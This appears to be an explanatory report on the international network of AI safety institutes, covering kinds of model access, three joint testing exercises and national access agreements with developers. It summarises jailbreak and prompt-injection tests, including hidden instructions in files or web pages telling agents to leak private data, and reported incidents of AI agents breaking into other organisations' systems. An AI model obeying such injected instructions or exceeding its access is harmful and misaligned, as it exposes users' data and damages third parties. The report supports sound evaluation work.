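# Open-weight models and developer access in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes

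## The Network and the kinds of access a tester can have

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is a group of ten government bodies that test advanced AI models and try to agree on how to test them. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most take part through an AI safety institute, a type of publicly funded technical office that governments began to set up in late 2023. Two of these offices appear often below: the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025.

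Leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to form the Network at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, where they signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) and declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network". Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Germany and Italy signed but did not join the Network, while Kenya joined that September without having signed.

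The Network launched in San Francisco in November 2024, with the US institute as first chair. In early December 2025, the members met in San Diego and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The UK became Network Coordinator, as the UK Government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name dropped "safety", and the members described their work from then on as the science of evaluation. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that US participation should promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence". The members met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a machine-learning conference. They marked the completion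 of their first best practice document and planned further guidance on AI agents, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### What the Network can require

The Network can require very little, and its founding texts give neither it nor any member a right to examine a model. In the Seoul Statement, the signatories listed steps that cooperation "may include", such as sharing information about models' capabilities, limitations and risks "as appropriate". The mission statement that members adopted for the launch describes the Network as "a forum that brings together technical expertise from around the world". NIST's *Launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, the US fact sheet on the San Francisco meeting, lists safety research, best practices for testing, common approaches to matters such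 as interpreting test results, and inclusion and information sharing as areas of work, but does not list access to models.

The Seoul signatories also did not settle how the Network would make decisions. Allen and Adamson observed in 2024 that members would by default act by consensus or opt in to each project, because there were no rules on leadership or voting. They also warned that institutes might face legal limits on sharing sensitive information about models with one another. So in practice the Network can convene its members, publish guidance and organise joint tests on models that participants can obtain. It cannot order a developer to hand anything over, or an institute to share what a developer gave it in confidence.

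Governments were arranging access with companies at the national level before the Network existed. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the same ten countries and the EU that later signed in Seoul discussed testing with the main AI companies. *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's summary published by the UK Government, records a growing role for governments in ensuring external evaluation of frontier models "developed within their countries". Governments would share the results, where safe, with other countries where the model was to be deployed, but access itself remained a voluntary arrangement between a company and a government. In a statement to Parliament after the summit, the UK government welcomed commitments from the companies to let its new institute test their frontier models before deployment.

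The EU is a partial exception. In the CSIS survey of members' functions, its AI Office was the only body with a regulatory role. Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also commit to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the Code does not specify what this means in practice. These obligations come from EU rules, and membership of the Network does not extend them to the other nine members.

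### Forms of access

A trained language model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, together with the code that runs them. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the file, which lets anyone with suitable hardware run it. It is closed-weight if outsiders can use it only through the developer's own service or an authorised host.

**Downloaded weights** give a tester the most technical freedom. Researchers call this white-box access, a term from software security. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines it to include "weights, activations, gradients, and the ability to fine-tune the model". Activations are the intermediate values the model computes on its way to an answer, gradients show how the result would change if the weights changed slightly, and fine-tuning is further training on examples the tester chooses. With this access,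 a tester can try to train the refusals out of a model or search its internal states for dangerous abilities and hidden behaviours. Charnock and colleagues report from earlier experiments that questioning alone can miss these entirely. The tester can also run the same test on the same file a year later. The developer consents once, by publishing the weights, and may attach licence terms but cannot recall the copies.

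Self-hosting a model takes powerful hardware and careful setup. Llama 3.1 405B, the Meta model used in the Network's first joint exercise, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up about 810 gigabytes, far more memory than an ordinary computer has. A tester who compresses the parameters to save space, or sets up the software wrongly, may end up measuring a worse model than the one the developer released. The members flagged this risk for self-hosted models in NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026).

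Testing that starts once the weights are available for download also comes too late to hold back the release, however skilled the tester. By then everyone else has the weights too, including whoever the tester is worried about. A bad result can still prompt warnings and defences, or affect the next release.

**The ordinary public interface** is the access any customer gets. Researchers call it black-box access because the tester writes inputs and reads outputs but cannot see what happens in between. It suits questions about how the product behaves in ordinary use, such as how often it refuses harmful requests or whether it refuses less reliably in Korean than in English. It is much less suited to questions about underlying ability. Charnock and colleagues point out that a deployed model's safeguards can hide what the model is able to do, and that query limits may leave too few results for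 sound statistics.

The developer consents through its terms of service, so an institute can start work without a special agreement. But the developer can close an account, change a filter or retire the version under test at any time, and a second institute trying to repeat the first one's work may be testing something different without knowing it. This route also allows testing only after release, since the model is already on sale.

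**Early access to a near-final version** allows pre-deployment testing, which means testing a model before its public release. The tester depends on the developer's cooperation if the weights are unpublished, as they are for every closed-weight model and for an open-weight model before its release day. A company that learns of a dangerous ability at this stage can strengthen its safeguards or postpone the launch.

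The developer decides how deep such access goes. It may offer only black-box querying, or it may add some grey-box access, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. With these, a tester can directly estimate how likely an answer is instead of having to sample the model repeatedly. Charnock and colleagues also explain that a company may hesitate to share these probabilities because they can allow an outsider to work out features of the model's design. They think companies can manage most such risks through controlled interfaces, confidentiality agreements or testing on the company's premises.

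Time is the other constraint, and probably the more severe one. Under the EU Code, 20 business days is the appropriate minimum for most model evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, UK AISI and the private evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), UK AISI estimated that its lightest tier of automated tests took one to two weeks from start to finished report. For the deepest tier, which involves expert attackers and sometimes trials on human subjects, the testing alone could take several weeks. With a longer window, though, the developer may keep changing the model, and the public may receive a different version from the one the institute examined.

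Developers consent to this access separately for each tester, usually through a voluntary agreement, and can decline to offer their next model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that companies typically grant non-public access through one-off contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and that they can strongly influence the timing and scope of an assessment and what the assessor publishes. Governments have still done a good deal of testing under such agreements. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements by May 2026, some on unreleased models.

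**A version with safeguards reduced or removed** lets a tester measure abilities that the public version's safeguards block. Suppose a tester gives the public version of a model a hundred hacking tasks, and it completes three, fails at two and refuses the other ninety-five. The tester learns that the refusals mostly hold against plain requests, but learns almost nothing about what the model could do for an attacker who found a way around them. The tester then asks the developer for a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse and runs without filters on inputs and outputs. This version completes sixty of the tasks, which gives the tester a far better estimate of what a successful attacker would gain.

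Testing whether a model's refusals can withstand a determined effort to break them requires the version that the public will get, with every filter running as it will on release day. The helpful-only version has no refusals to test. UK AISI therefore asked in *Early lessons* for both versions, along with the ability to turn safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model through the developer's interface. Under the Network's guidance, testers should also record whether safeguards were enabled and justify the choice.

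Developers have reason to be careful with an unguarded version of a model, because a dishonest or careless evaluator could use it for the very things the safeguards exist to prevent. UK AISI has therefore restricted each exercise to named staff and used code names for the companies and the tests. According to NIST, developers "frequently" supply CAISI with such versions. Again, only the developer can consent, and it can switch the version off at any time. With an open-weight model, however, a tester or an attacker can try to produce an unguarded version by fine-tuning, without anyone's help.

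**Internal information** concerns how the developer built and tested the model. The 2024 paper on black-box audits calls this "outside-the-box" access. Charnock and colleagues divide it into training data, the configuration of the deployed system, internal evaluations and safety measures. It helps testers interpret results more than produce them. A high score on a biology test means less if the questions were in the training data, and a low score means less if the company's own staff got much better performance from the same model. Even a small disclosure can be useful, such as the bare assurance OpenAI once gave the evaluator METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results.

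Publishing weights does not publish any of this. A tester who has downloaded a model can inspect every weight but still has no record of what the developer trained it on, so the developer's consent matters for this form of access whether the model is open-weight or closed-weight. The developer can share some documents and refuse others, stop sharing at any time, and restrict by contract what a tester repeats, but it cannot take back what the tester has already learned.

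Pressure for more of this kind of access has grown quickly. The heads of several leading companies called for outside evaluators to work inside their firms, and then, in September 2026, more than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories want every frontier company to admit such evaluators and let them assess its training, oversight and safeguard practices as well as its models. Their conditions include full editorial control for the evaluators and openness about the access they received. Companies are free to refuse these requests.

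For the Network, the main practical distinction is between access that a developer has already given to everyone and access that it must grant to a particular institute. All ten institutes can download an open-weight model on the day it is released, if they can get the hardware. To test an unreleased closed-weight model, each institute needs the developer's permission, and permission given to the British or American institute does not automatically extend to the Kenyan or Australian one. The Network's joint exercises have mostly used open-weight models, although the third, in 2025, also included closed-weight ones. This raises the questions of how much the ten institutes could learn together from models that were already public, and what kept them from testing unreleased ones together.

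## What the joint exercises tested, and why mostly open-weight models

The Network has published three joint exercises, each timed for a Network meeting, in San Francisco (November 2024), Paris (February 2025) and Vancouver (July 2025). The institutes mostly ran existing tests on the same models and compared how the testing went. Each time, they wrote that they cared more about the method than the scores. The scores are still useful, partly because they show how easily competent teams can get different results from the same model.

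### The pilot on Llama 3.1 405B

In October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B on three public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the passage does not answer, so a model that makes up an answer loses marks. MMMLU tests models in fourteen languages.

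On GSM8K, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The US and Singapore used the same eight examples, but the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that Singapore measured 89.9% accuracy and the US 96.4%. The teams then shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together and found two causes. They had set different limits on the length of the model's replies, and a short limit can cut a model off before it reaches its answer. Their programs also extracted the final answer differently, so a correct answer could be marked wrong. Fixing these differences raised Singapore's score to 96.2%, which closed almost all of the gap.

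| Institute | GSM8K accuracy (%) | SQuAD2.0 score (F1, %) | Prompting on SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8 | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4 | 82.7 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

The SQuAD2.0 scores, which combine precision and recall into one figure, differed because the US team had spent extra time refining its instructions and had asked the model to reason before answering, not because anyone had made a mistake. The US score was 9.4 points higher than the UK's. The lower score is probably closer to what a casual user would get, while the higher one is a better guide to what the model can do.

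Only the US ran MMMLU. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, but the US team had written its worked examples in English even when testing other languages. Members concluded that native speakers should help design such tests, and they built the second exercise around that idea.

### Ten languages and two open-weight models

For the second exercise, Singapore tested Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, and Google's Gemma 2 (27B) in ten languages, including English, French, Kiswahili and Telugu. The members published a summary in February 2025 and a full report that June. The full report, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), describes more than 6,000 newly translated prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its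 rules). A third language model graded the answers, a method called LLM-as-a-judge, and then people at the institutes graded them.

Human graders judged one model's answers acceptable 85.1% of the time on average and the other's 73.7%. The members did not reveal which model was which. Safeguards mostly worked slightly less well in other languages than in English, and protection against jailbreaking was the weakest. In Japan's own tests, attempts to override one model's instructions succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. For the other model, the figures were 33% and 23%.

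The automated judge disagreed with the human graders on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. Most often, it failed to flag answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful content. In one example, a user who had a lock of a named man's hair asked about running a DNA test on it. The model explained what the test would require and added legal cautions. The judge accepted the answer because it was factual and carried a warning, but the human grader rejected it for seeming to help.

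Vij and colleagues say both models have 20 to 30 billion parameters. That is right for Gemma 2 (27B) but almost certainly wrong for Mistral Large. They do not give the version, but Mistral lists 123 billion parameters for Mistral Large 2, the open-weight version from July 2024. If the Network used that version, it was about four and a half times the size of Gemma 2, and the 11-point gap was between models of very different sizes. Because the results are anonymous, outside readers cannot tell whether the larger model did better.

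The UK also ran Mistral Large on two cybersecurity benchmarks, one of which France had developed internally. Japan and South Korea translated the tasks to see whether the language changed the model's hacking ability. This time the members agreed on their prompts before starting, and they said this saved much of the checking that the pilot had needed. The February summary, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025), gives no cyber scores and warns readers not to treat any of the tests as a judgment on whether a system is safe to release.

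### Agents, and the first closed-weight models

The third exercise moved from chatbots to agents, which are language models that can use tools and take several steps on their own. Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the other, on cybersecurity. The United States was not among the nine members that took part, although the cybersecurity tests used software that CAISI had written.

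This exercise used both closed-weight and open-weight models, although the Network's exercises are commonly described as tests of open-weight models only. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists two agents for the fraud and leakage strand, the larger, closed-weight Model A and the smaller, open-weight Model B. The two judges were also one of each type. Each agent faced 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools so that mistakes could not cause real-world harm. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake identity. In others the user's request was innocent, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. A third group tested whether the agent would notice a risk in an ordinary request, such as a password in a batch of posts it had been asked to publish.

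Model A passed about 46% of the tasks on average and Model B about 23%. Model A did better in every language, though the gap was much smaller in French than in English. It would be easy to conclude that closed-weight models make safer agents, but the test cannot support this, because Model A was also the larger of the two. South Korea's additional tests suggest that size matters by itself. Its team ran smaller and larger versions of two open-weight models and found that the larger version usually passed more tasks, with one exception on fraud. (Automated judges graded these runs, so the pattern is only suggestive.)

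Language support may also have affected Model B's score, since its developer officially supported only three of the nine languages. The scoring also mixed safety with competence, because an agent failed an innocent task if it either refused the task or could not use the tools. In English, the agents failed to carry out roughly 30% of the innocent tasks. Some of Model B's low score may therefore reflect difficulty using the tools.

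A more basic problem with crediting closed weights is that publishing a model's parameters does not change how it answers a prompt. If closed-weight models do behave more safely as a group, the cause must be something that tends to accompany closed weights, such as different safety training or filters on the developer's service. To identify the cause, the institutes would have to compare models that differ in one such factor and are otherwise alike.

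For the cyber strand, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested Models E and F, which the organisers called open-source. They used Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking puzzles, and Intercode, a set of 79 easier ones. In the baseline runs for one comparison, Model E solved 67.5% of Intercode and 10.5% of Cybench, while Model F solved 56.5% of Intercode and 8.2% of Cybench.

The teams then changed one setting at a time to see what difference it made. Most changes had little effect, except for changes to temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. Model E's performance fell as the temperature rose, by about 39% on Intercode between the lowest and highest settings, while Model F's hardly changed. UK AISI's summary of the same work, *International joint testing exercise*, swaps the two models' letters, as do the closing findings of the full report, but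 the detailed analysis consistently identifies Model E as the sensitive one. According to that analysis, Model F was probably less sensitive because it ran with extra limits that stopped it from choosing very unlikely words.

Reading the transcripts revealed problems that the scores did not show. The instructions for one Intercode task were to open a file called "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", and this alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's.

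### Why the institutes mostly chose open weights

The members have given few reasons for their choice of models. They called the pilot a proof of concept for international testing and did not explain why they chose an open-weight model for it. For the second exercise, Vij and colleagues wrote that using two models would allow comparison and capture some variety in design and in approaches to refusal. For the third, Seah and colleagues wrote that the members chose models that varied in size and access, and that the agents also needed a built-in ability to use tools.

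None of these accounts says that a lack of access to closed-weight models led to the choice. That inference, as it is usually put, goes too far. Any institute could have paid to use a closed-weight model that was already on the market, and in 2025 the Network tested one as an agent and used another as a judge. Nothing in the published design of those tests required more than a customer's access. A narrower and more plausible explanation is that the members had no arrangement for testing an unreleased closed-weight model together. The US and UK institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release in late 2024, but under their own agreements with the developers.

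The practical advantages of open weights are also inferences, though the exercises provide some evidence for them. The most obvious advantage is that **every institute can run the same file**. This helped in the pilot because, when the teams' scores disagreed, they could rule out a secret change to the model. However, institutes that start from the same file may still end up running different models.

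Two institutes could both truthfully report testing Llama 3.1 405B and have run different versions of its parameters, largely because of memory. The model needs 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter and 405 at one byte. A typical server for this work in 2024 had eight chips with 80 gigabytes each, or 640 gigabytes in total. Only the one-byte version fit on a single server, so testers had a strong incentive to use it. Storing each parameter in one byte means rounding it, which slightly changes the probability of each next word. This usually does not matter, but one different word early in a chain of reasoning can lead to a different answer.

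The pilot teams listed rounding, hardware and cloud hosting among the choices that may change results, although they traced their own GSM8K gap to other causes. In the second exercise, Japan and Australia repeated some tests on different computing setups to look for such effects. These effects can still occur with open weights, but the tester can choose and record the numerical precision. Customers of a closed-weight model often cannot find out what precision the developer is using.

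Self-hosting gives an institute more freedom to experiment. France ran the full set of fraud and leakage tasks on a model it hosted itself, using a revised prompt that told the judge to also check whether the agent's tools had failed. Self-hosting also lets an institute keep its test questions private. This would matter for tests like France's internal cyber benchmark, since a developer that sees the questions could end up training on them.

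The second exercise tested Mistral Large 2, which Mistral retired from its service on 30 March 2025, less than two months after the Network published its summary. Anyone who kept a copy of the weights can still repeat the tests under the licence, which, as Willison noted in *Mistral Large 2*, covers research and non-commercial use.

South Korea's comparison across sizes also required several versions of a model with known sizes. Open-weight developers often publish these, while closed-weight developers may sell a small and a large version without disclosing their sizes.

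Freedom to publish was probably a smaller reason for choosing open-weight models than it seems. With open weights, the members needed no developer's approval to release their findings, and in the pilot they named the model beside every score. But in the second exercise they named the two models without saying which score belonged to which, and in the third they named none. If freedom to publish had been their main reason, they would probably have used it more.

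The institutes also made little use of the technical access that open weights give. In all three exercises, they sent prompts and graded the results, much as a customer of a closed-weight model could. The published designs don't include training the models further or studying their internal states. So the main benefit of open weights was probably that the institutes didn't have to negotiate access with developers.

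### How far the findings carry

The organisers acknowledged that GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 were probably saturated, meaning that strong models all score so well that the tests no longer separate them. Corrected GSM8K scores were already around 96%, leaving little room for improvement. On Cybench, the models solved only about one task in ten, so there were few successes to study. A change of settings could therefore hardly show up in these results but matter a great deal for a better model.

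The findings on token limits show most clearly why results from the tested models may not hold for more capable ones. A token is a word or part of a word, and the limit caps how many an agent can use on one attempt. Model E reached its limit of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but doubling the limit barely helped because the model was mostly repeating itself. Seah and colleagues warned that more capable models might benefit from a higher limit, and that a low one could hide their real ability. The Network's 2026 guidance cites UK AISI research that gives this warning some support, since larger token budgets raised success rates on cyber tasks.

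A model can also appear safe because it is less capable. Canada's team found that, in Farsi, both agents were often less likely to follow malicious instructions hidden in a file or web page. The team attributed this to the agents' trouble with Farsi, not to better judgement, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. Tests of today's open-weight models may therefore make stronger models seem safer than they are, whether their weights are open or closed. The cyber teams also cautioned that results from two openly released models may not apply to larger, closed-weight systems.

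Some of the lessons about method would hold for any reasonably good model, which is a fair defence of the pilot, since the institutes wanted to improve their methods. A program that misreads answers will misread them from any model, and the wrong file name would trip up a stronger agent too, though it might recover. But other lessons depend on the model. Models E and F responded differently to the same changes in temperature, and a judge that can grade a simple chatbot's answers may miss a more capable agent's deception. The advice to check the settings for each new model therefore applies widely, even though the particular settings don't carry over.

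### From exercises to guidance

The members do not appear to have published a fourth joint exercise as of early December 2026. They turned to written guidance instead, beginning with a preliminary consensus after the San Diego meeting. Their best practice document of July 2026, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, is for third-party evaluators, who may have little money or computing power, and covers tests that a program or another language model can grade.

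The document draws on members' work in general and does not cite the joint exercises by name, so any link to them is partly inferred, but the resemblance is strong. It recommends that evaluators check automated judges against human graders, watch for saturated benchmarks, start with small trial runs and read the transcripts of failures. It also recommends agreeing on methods before testing begins, which the pilot teams had discussed after their GSM8K scores failed to match. Its most prominent acknowledged source is a draft guide from NIST. The members left safeguard testing and agents, the main subjects of the second and third exercises, for other publications.

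The guidance on model access is mostly about keeping good records. The same model may have different abilities depending on which company serves it, so evaluators should note the provider and anything they know about its setup. They should also compare their early results with the developer's own scores or other published evaluations, and investigate any large difference. This check works well for public models, but an unreleased model may have no published scores to compare with. NAAIMES also offers no advice on how to obtain an unreleased model or share it among institutes.

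## How members' access agreements with developers compare

Three members have well-documented ways to examine closed-weight models more closely than ordinary customers can. In the United States, companies have agreed to provide models before release. The United Kingdom has tested unreleased models since its institute's early days, but the government's published memoranda with developers barely mention testing. The European Union has a legal power to demand access, although it may not cover unreleased models.

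### The United States

The US institute signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Such memoranda state what the parties intend to do and usually aren't legally binding. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each one set up a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also research ways to evaluate models and reduce their risks.

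NIST announced these terms but does not appear to have published the memoranda themselves. The announcement omits details such as how long before release the institute receives a model and whether it may publish findings that the company dislikes. It is also unclear who decides which models are "major". If the company does, it could call a significant update minor and withhold it without penalty. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* contrasts the voluntary memoranda with SB 1047, a California bill that would have penalised violations.

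Under the agreements, the US institute planned to work closely with its UK counterpart, another Network member, when giving the two companies feedback on safety improvements. The two institutes already had a memorandum to develop tests together, share information and exchange staff, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. Neither the agreements nor the memorandum entitled the UK to receive a model that a company had supplied to the US.

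On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which also cover testing before and after release. NIST added that the earlier partnerships had changed to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* described the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships as "ongoing" under updated memoranda. Neither account gives the date of the renegotiation or the changed terms.

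The US institute's public descriptions of its agreements shifted from mainly safety in 2024 to mainly national security in 2026, when it wanted the government to understand "the state of international AI competition". The new agreements support testing in classified environments, and evaluators from other US agencies may take part. The 2026 announcement does not mention the UK institute. This doesn't show that cooperation had ended, but results from classified tests are probably harder to share with foreign governments.

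NIST published its figure of more than 40 completed evaluations on the day CAISI announced the three new agreements, so the figure covers work done before then. It also seems to combine tests before release with assessments afterwards, and NIST does not say how many there were of each. Some evaluations need no agreement with the developer. For example, CAISI has published an evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, that it could have carried out on downloaded weights. NIST does not say whether the total includes this evaluation.

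The agreements still let the company decide what it supplies. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with fewer safeguards, but no public information shows that they have to. In August 2026, the White House finalised a framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced US models. Stanciuc reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026) that this framework was also voluntary.

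### The United Kingdom

The UK was testing companies' models well before it published any memorandum with a developer. Isaac and Larter (2025) write in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* that Google DeepMind had worked with the institute since November 2023 to test its most capable models. The institute also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in June 2024 and shared the results with its US counterpart, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. The government's memorandum with Anthropic came eight months later, so the institute must have had access to the model under some other arrangement.

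The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which houses UK AISI, has published memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The memoranda deal mostly with economic growth, scientific research and public services, and contain very little about testing.

DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) is mainly about using AI to improve government services and support the economy. On security, the parties agreed that they "will continue their research collaboration" through UK AISI to understand what AI systems can do and what risks they pose. They did not promise access to any model, before or after release, and the memorandum does not include the terms of their existing collaboration.

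The July 2025 OpenAI memorandum also covers data centres and the use of AI in government, and its wording on testing is weaker still. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) says the parties' cooperation "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with UK AISI, along with possible research on safety and safeguards. It, too, contains no promise to supply a model.

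Google DeepMind went further in December 2025, when it agreed in DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) to give UK AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models". The parties do not define this phrase, which could mean access before release, or deeper or faster access than other outsiders get. They use similar wording to promise British scientists "priority access" to research tools such as AlphaGenome for purposes other than safety testing. The memorandum lasts 36 months, while the other two have no end date.

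Isaac and Larter say that the Google DeepMind partnership will include shared access to the company's models and data, and joint publications. They mention a new memorandum "focused on foundational security and safety research". That description doesn't fit DSIT's text well, since the text also covers schools and public services, so there may be a separate document that neither side has published.

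All three published memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding, but they allow for separate binding agreements. Those agreements could cover the details that matter most to testers, including confidentiality, which model version the developer supplies and who approves publication. If such agreements exist, the published memoranda are a poor guide to what UK AISI receives.

There is some evidence that developers give more access than their agreements promise. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI reported on voluntary work with UK AISI and CAISI to find weaknesses in the companies' safeguards. Whittaker, in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, notes that the developers provided "deep system access" for this work.

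A company can also withhold a model. Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to UK AISI in September 2026, according to Ruberry's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Anthropic's published memorandum did not require it to submit the model. In October, after a White House request had briefly put British access in doubt, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that testing before release would continue, as Stan reported in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026).

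### The European Union

*Article 92* of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, lets the EU's AI Office demand access to general-purpose models without the developer's consent. These models can perform many different tasks and include the large language models that the Network tests.

The Office would normally start by asking the developer for documents and other information. If the answers are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying with the Act, the Office can evaluate the model itself after consulting the AI Board, which represents the EU's member states. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, dangers large enough to affect the EU as a whole, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. The Commission then sends the developer a request for access stating the legal basis, the reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing.

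Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can ask a developer for, among other things, model weights, source code, the infrastructure that runs the model, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. This can give testers more access than they would get by downloading an open-weight model. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logs of the testers' activity, which helps keep the test questions private.

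A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026) that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Christoph gives a maximum of 1% for refusing access, but Article 101 of the EU AI Act applies the 3% maximum to refusals as well.

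These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Before then, the AI Office could only approach developers informally. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers whose models pose systemic risks, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

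OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that received requests for information from the EU AI Office. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, links the requests to incidents in which the companies' AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. The companies had already disclosed some documents voluntarily, but the Office considered them insufficient. Legal experts disagreed about whether the AI Act applied. As of early December 2026, the Office does not appear to have used its power to demand access to a model.

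It is also uncertain whether that power covers unreleased models. In *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, Stan (2026) reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but Article 92 does not say so. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A developer could argue that the Office therefore has no power to evaluate an unreleased model.

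The Office could reasonably reply that a finished model awaiting launch may no longer be in development, especially if the company's staff already use it for ordinary work. The Commission can also order urgent measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act. This suggests that the Act has some force before release, although the Commission could use the same measure to stop further supply of a model already on sale.

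Even if the Office wins that argument, Article 92 does not require developers to submit every new model. The Office has to choose a case, justify it and find people to do the work. The unit responsible had 36 staff when the powers began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Christoph cites a recommendation from the organisation Pour Demain for at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. The Commission can also appoint outside experts, who must keep what they learn confidential.

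Negotiation remains useful even for a government with legal powers. In September 2026, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking abilities that was available only to approved organisations. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that Brussels had negotiated for this access. The agency is separate from the AI Office, and Anthropic had already released the model to a limited group, so this was not pre-release testing by the Office.

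### The other seven members

At least one of the other seven members, Japan, appears to have an agreement with a developer, a memorandum of cooperation that its institute signed with Anthropic in October 2025. But the memorandum's existence does not show that Japan receives unreleased models, since cooperation can mean research on test methods or general exchanges of information.

Australia signed a memorandum with the UK in May 2026, while its own institute was still being set up. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) describes plans to share information about AI risks and good testing practice, do research together and support the Network. The memorandum could help Australia build a competent testing team, but it does not give that team access to a company's models, because no company is a party to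 it.

The AI Act applies in France, but Article 92 gives the power to evaluate models to the AI Office and the Commission, so the French institute cannot use it to demand access to a model. France, like Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea, may have its own arrangements with developers, but these can be hard for outsiders to detect. For example, UK AISI had been working with Google DeepMind for about 15 months before the British government published its first memorandum with any of the three companies.

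### Who can test a closed-weight model before release

| Arrangement | Access before release | Versions supplied | Publication and sharing | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US with OpenAI and Anthropic, August 2024, later renegotiated | Yes, for "major new models" | Terms unpublished; CAISI often receives versions with fewer safeguards | Publication terms unpublished; joint feedback with the UK planned in 2024 | No |
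| US with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 | Yes | Terms unpublished; CAISI often receives versions with fewer safeguards | Publication terms unpublished; other US agencies may take part | Terms unpublished |
| UK with Anthropic, February 2025 | No clause | No clause | No clause | No |
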